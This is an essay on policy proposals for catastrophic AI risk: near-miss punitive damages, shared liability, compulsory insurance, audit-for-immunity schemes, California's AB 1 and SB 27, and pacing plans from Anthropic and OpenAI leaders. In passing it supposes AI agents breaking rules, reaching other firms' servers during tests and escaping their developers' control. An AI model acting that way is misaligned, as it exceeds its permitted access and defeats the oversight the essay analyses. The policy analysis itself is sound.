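Damages and insurance are the only proposals that would make a firm pay money for catastrophic risk, and both work badly for the largest disasters. Audits, shutdown powers and limits on research work even if a firm could pay little, but they depend on someone outside the firm knowing what its models can do. California's newest bills would do the most to provide that knowledge, although some of their most important numbers are still blank.

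### Damages for near misses

A developer that takes the standard precautions is unlikely to lose a negligence case today, even if its engineers knew that users could get around the filters, because courts rarely ask whether it should have released the model at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier models, as they do to blasting with dynamite, so that a firm would pay for the harm it caused even if it had been careful.

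He expects this to hold back only models whose dangers are about as great as their benefits, because customers would pay enough to cover the risk of anything more valuable. That is too optimistic if many of the benefits go to people who don't pay for the model. A developer whose model speeds up vaccine research earns only what the researchers pay, so full liability could stop it from releasing a model that does more good than harm.

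Strict liability also cannot make a firm pay more than it is worth. Weil's solution is punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If a model caused limited harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, its developer would also pay for the risk of that catastrophe.

In Dean Ball's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, the firm is worth $800 billion, so it would not pay for the other $4.2 trillion of damage. Courts would have to collect that amount through punitive damages for the near misses that happen for each catastrophe. The 0.1% yearly chance of the attack used in the table is again an invented figure.

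| Near misses per catastrophe | How often one happens | Punitive damages for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Once a year | $4.2 billion |
| 10 | Once a century | $420 billion |
| 1 | Once in a thousand years | $4.2 trillion, more than the firm has |

With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the firm would expect to pay $4.2 billion a year in punitive damages, on top of the $0.8 billion it already stands to lose. The total equals society's expected loss of $5 billion. The firm would then buy the $2 billion safeguard that halves the risk, provided it also halved near misses. With ten near misses per catastrophe, a manager who stays for five years has about a 5% chance of seeing a near miss, and may well ignore the threat of punitive damages. Weil accepts that his plan fails if near misses are rare. In that case he would consider requiring government approval before a release, as for medicines.

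American courts can't easily adopt the plan on their own. They award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and have no precedent for charging a defendant for harm that never happened, according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route. But even with legislation, the awards might be unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and an award of $4.2 billion for a hack that did $10 million of damage would be 420 times the compensation.

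A court would also have to estimate how many near misses happen per catastrophe. After the Hugging Face hack, one expert might have said 100 and another 10,000, which would put the award at either $42 billion or $420 million.

A firm could also prevent the near misses without reducing the risk of the $5 trillion attack. Suppose that for $100 million a year it can install a patch that stops its agents from reaching other companies' servers during tests, but does nothing about their tendency to break rules. The patch would save the firm $4.2 billion a year in punitive damages. With the near misses gone, the $2 billion safeguard would again save only $0.4 billion, so the firm wouldn't buy it.

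Weil concedes the problem in a comment below his summary. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. This limit would stop firms from wasting money on patches. But where a patch is the cheapest fix, the limit would also remove most of the punitive damages and leave the firm with the weak incentive it started with.

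Large awards would also give firms a reason to hide near misses. A developer that would owe billions for each near miss that reaches court has little reason to look for ones that no victim has noticed. Near-miss damages therefore need to be paired with mandatory incident reporting that has a low threshold, which SB 53 does not provide.

### Making rivals pay the rest

If a catastrophe did more damage than the responsible firm could pay for, Friedman would make the other frontier developers cover the excess. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula would estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Developers would then have a financial reason to watch one another.

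Suppose the developer that might cause the $5 trillion attack is worth $800 billion, and its two rivals are worth $2 trillion and $1.2 trillion. Its bankruptcy would leave $4.2 trillion unpaid, which is more than the rivals' combined $3.2 trillion, so they would owe everything they have. Halving the 0.1% yearly chance of the attack would save the rivals an average of $1.6 billion a year and the smallest firm $0.4 billion. These savings add up to $2 billion, the price of the safeguard, so the rivals might pay for most of it.

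The plan gives the careless firm no new reason to be careful, because the most it can lose is still its own value. It works only if rivals can see what the firm is doing and make it stop. But competitors guard that kind of information, and developers that agree on safety rules risk another antitrust suit, though Friedman suggests writing an exemption into the law. If the formula counted computing power but not the quality of testing, a developer could also reduce its share by shrinking but not by being more careful.

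The disaster that made the rivals liable would also reduce what they could pay. If it halved the value of every AI company, the two in this example could contribute $1.6 trillion instead of $3.2 trillion. One firm's mistake could bankrupt the whole industry, including its most careful members.

Friedman is wary of bankrupting even the firm responsible for the harm, because it might be close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might go to less scrupulous companies. Rivals could start paying before the firm ran out of money, perhaps through loans to it. But the sooner they paid, the less the firm would lose, and the less reason it would have to be careful.

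Both Weil's plan and Friedman's require a court to find somebody liable. If victims can't prove that a model contributed to an engineered virus, there are no damages to increase or excess to share.

### A compulsory insurer for catastrophes

Trout would require a few frontier developers to each carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against a short list of catastrophes. The policy couldn't exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or widespread trouble caused by AI agents. A developer couldn't satisfy the rule with a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else.

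Trout's conversations with ordinary insurers suggest that they would not offer much more than $500 million of such cover. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could force the insurance industry to create a joint pool. Trout prefers the mutual because it could borrow engineers from its members and would return its surplus to them, so they would gain when it prevented losses. As the only insurer in its market, it could also invest in safety research without a cheaper competitor copying the results and taking its clients.

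He expects little from a broader rule requiring many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of insurance against every kind of AI harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the rule allowed it, and they would mostly wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use their captives, which are insurance companies they own.

Even Trout's $2 billion of cover is only 0.1% of the value of a $2 trillion company, so it does almost nothing about losses that exceed the firm's value. It works better against overconfidence, because a manager who thinks a catastrophe will never happen still has to pay this year's premium. At 10% of the cover, about the level Trout calls exorbitant, the premium would be $200 million a year. If an insurer offered to halve it in return for better security, any improvement costing less than $100 million a year would be worth buying.

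That discount wouldn't pay for the $2 billion safeguard. But an insurer can also refuse cover until a developer takes a particular precaution, and under the mandate a developer couldn't lawfully operate without cover. Refusal is a much stronger threat than a higher premium, and the insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability of a disaster to use it.

#### What nuclear and cyber insurers have managed

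Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required owners of American reactors to carry insurance, and insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, to provide it. The pool inspects each site and adds a surcharge where it finds weaknesses. Its ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports.

The pool's members seem to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from the premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had estimated the rate at once in 20,000. A 1992 study compared both estimates with the accident record and found the insurers' more accurate.

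But it is hard to say how much safer the insurers made the plants, because a federal regulator also licenses and inspects them. The Act caps what owners owe after an accident. Weil argues that such a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent disasters. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison for AI, and its record is less encouraging. Insurers have made money on it, paying out about $32 for every $100 of premiums in 2017, the year of the destructive NotPetya attack. But they protected themselves partly by excluding catastrophes or limiting cover for them, which Trout's rule would forbid. They are also much better at pricing the whole market than at telling careful clients from careless ones, though some require specific precautions, such as two-step login.

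Insurers have done worst with dangers they had not imagined. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout points out that governments and markets did not foresee the attacks either. Engineered viruses and escaped AI agents are at least familiar worries now, but a developer may replace its best model within months, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades. An insurer's inspectors would have to start again with each new model.

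### Audits in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes nearly the opposite of stricter liability. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those certified would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The plan addresses officials' lack of expertise, and private auditors could probably revise their standards faster than a legislature can revise a law.

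Developers can stay out of the plan, so no certifier can require more than the protection is worth to developers. The $5 trillion attack is a case of misuse, so the protection would save Ball's firm at most $0.8 billion a year. The firm might accept audits and safeguards that cost $500 million, but it would reject a certifier that required the $2 billion safeguard. The plan therefore doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. The protection is worth even less for fraud, because victims rarely sue.

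Certifiers might also compete for clients by being lenient, unless the government was willing to shut down bad ones. If an audit missed a fault, victims could not sue the developer over it. This protection from lawsuits does not cover loss of control, so a developer would still be liable if its own agents escaped.

California has adopted rules for AI auditors but not the legal protection. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for choosing independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits after that.

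The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2026), describes a small state commission that would write two kinds of standard. Ordinary auditors would check whether an AI system meets the requirements of state law, and verification organisations would check whether it goes well beyond them. The analysis mentions no legal protection for companies that pass, and missing a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

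Developers therefore can't get immunity too easily, but they also have less reason to volunteer for the tougher audit. Some might still volunteer to reassure customers or to show a court that they took reasonable care. OpenAI supported both bills. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission couldn't have the expertise to set standards for everything from hospitals to power grids. Business groups also told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", which is a good reason to build up the profession before relying on it.

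### California moves from plans to powers

Nine days after signing those laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presented the results on November 18. The state would set baseline standards, abandoning SB 53's main premise that a company should write its own safety plan. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to be able to shut their models down, and the state could order them to do so in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

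#### AB 1: evaluators and emergency orders

Two bills introduced on December 7 would put much of this into law. AB 1 would amend SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) outlines the main changes, Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) gives the new computation threshold, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the emergency orders.

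| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train a covered model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Who counts as a large developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $100 million in yearly spending on frontier research and development |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
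| Outside checks on large developers | None | Evaluators whom the state assigns to work inside the company |
| Emergency powers | None | Orders to suspend a model's training, use or release |

The lower threshold would cover roughly eighteen of the models on Epoch AI's May list instead of three. The spending test would apply to well-funded start-ups with few sales. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally as well as before releasing it, and recursive self-improvement would count as such a risk. Reportable incidents would also include losses of control like those of the summer.

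AB 1 mainly corrects the public's lack of information. A company that chooses its own evaluators may choose lenient ones, which it can't do if the state assigns them. Emergency orders would then let officials act on the evaluators' findings.

Such an order may still come too late. The one-hour deadline doesn't help while a company doesn't know it has an incident, and OpenAI noticed irregular activity months before it recognised the whole problem. Suspending a model that hospitals use could also cause harm, so officials might hesitate. And the state would need evaluators who understand the newest models well enough to argue with their developers, who employ most of the people with that expertise.

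#### SB 27: limits on AI-driven research

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is meant to address the race among AI developers directly. It would limit the share of computing power that very large developers may spend on frontier research and development. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research, though they could still test the model and sell access to it in the meantime. The rules would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*).

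The bill resembles the common rule in Gan's model, where labs accept a slower pace because their rivals must accept it too. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, hope it could gain about a year, though they call that quite optimistic. The bill would take effect on April 1, 2027, and they fear even that could be too late, because they expect AI systems to surpass human AI researchers at some point that year.

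The bill does not yet set the size of the share or the length of the wait. A percentage limit can also lose its effect as a company adds computing power. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power for research, and the law limits research to 30% of the total. Research falls to 30 units. If the company then triples its computing power, it can use 90 units for research, 50% more than before the law.

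Lifland and colleagues worry most about an exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, because a company might do its research with small models as these improve. The company could also let a start-up do the research with the company's latest model and then buy the results. For the first 18 months, companies' monthly reports on how they use their computing power would not need independent verification.

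The daily penalty is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but the percentage is also blank. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue could gain $2 billion by ignoring the waiting period for 28 days. If the percentage were 0.1%, the fine would be $20 million a day, or $560 million in total, and the developer would still come out $1.44 billion ahead. At 1%, the fine would total $5.6 billion, more than the developer gained. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to stop.

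Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's Jason Wolfe supports both bills, while another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, likes AB 1 but has doubts about limiting the share of computing power. Mowshowitz endorses both bills and argues that they would not protect the leading developers from competition, because those developers would bear the heaviest duties. The federal draft bill on preemption is a more serious threat, though nobody has formally introduced it. Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements.

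### Two plans from company leaders

Amodei has also moved from transparency towards binding rules. In a June essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he compared frontier models to aeroplanes and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release. He proposed that qualified outsiders test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

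His November plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further than his September proposal. It would still place evaluators inside companies, and it would let the government block risky training as well as risky releases. When a new model was much stronger than the last, its developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

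On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting AI's capability instead of time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits would change over time.

Amodei's waiting period is much easier to enforce, because officials can count days. But its length doesn't depend directly on how dangerous the model is. If evaluators find nothing in 90 days because they don't know what to look for, the developer may go ahead with a model that is just as dangerous as before. OpenAI's plan would in principle hold a model back until somebody had solved the problem. But it needs a good measure of capability and someone other than the developers to judge the safeguards.

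OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. After models have learned to predict text, developers teach them many skills through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. A limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, and a model could become far more dangerous without crossing the limit.

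An agreement among competitors would also risk antitrust action, which a legal limit would avoid. Newsweek reports that Microsoft has asked for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, and that the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, thinks industry standards "aren't enough on their own". *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture".

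### Four tests

| Proposal | Does it act before harm occurs? | Does it reach losses larger than the firm? | Does it cover loss of control as well as misuse? | Does it depend on information only the firm has? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | After a small harm, before a large one | Yes, if near misses are common | Yes | Yes, to judge how close the disaster was |
| Shared liability | Only if rivals apply pressure | Up to the value of the industry | Yes | Yes, and rivals need it too |
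| Compulsory insurance | Yes, through inspections and conditions | Hardly, with $2 billion of cover | Yes, if the policy names it | Yes, but the insurer can demand it |
| Certification for legal protection | Yes, for firms that join | No | The audits could, but the protection is only for misuse | Yes, but auditors see some of it |
| AB 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less, with the state's evaluators inside |
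| SB 27 | Yes | Yes | Mostly loss of control | Yes, until verification begins |
| Amodei's plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less, with outside testers and evaluators |
| Capability limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the measure is good | Yes, unless outsiders measure |

The direct rules pass the second test because they require a precaution whether or not it is profitable. A developer has to install the $2 billion safeguard if the state demands it, even though it saves the firm only $0.4 billion. The drawback is that officials must decide which precautions are worth having, and they know less about a firm's models than the firm does. A firm that had to pay the full cost of a disaster would make that decision itself, but none of the financial proposals reliably makes firms pay it.

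Evaluators inside the companies would also help the other proposals work. Courts could use their records to judge how close a near miss came to disaster, and insurers could use them to tell careful developers from careless ones. A state that adopted AB 1 first could therefore more easily add stricter liability or compulsory insurance later. The reverse order would be harder, because firms already facing billions in damages for every near miss would probably fight to keep evaluators out.

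No proposal in the table does much about models whose weights are already public, or about foreign developers with no American assets.
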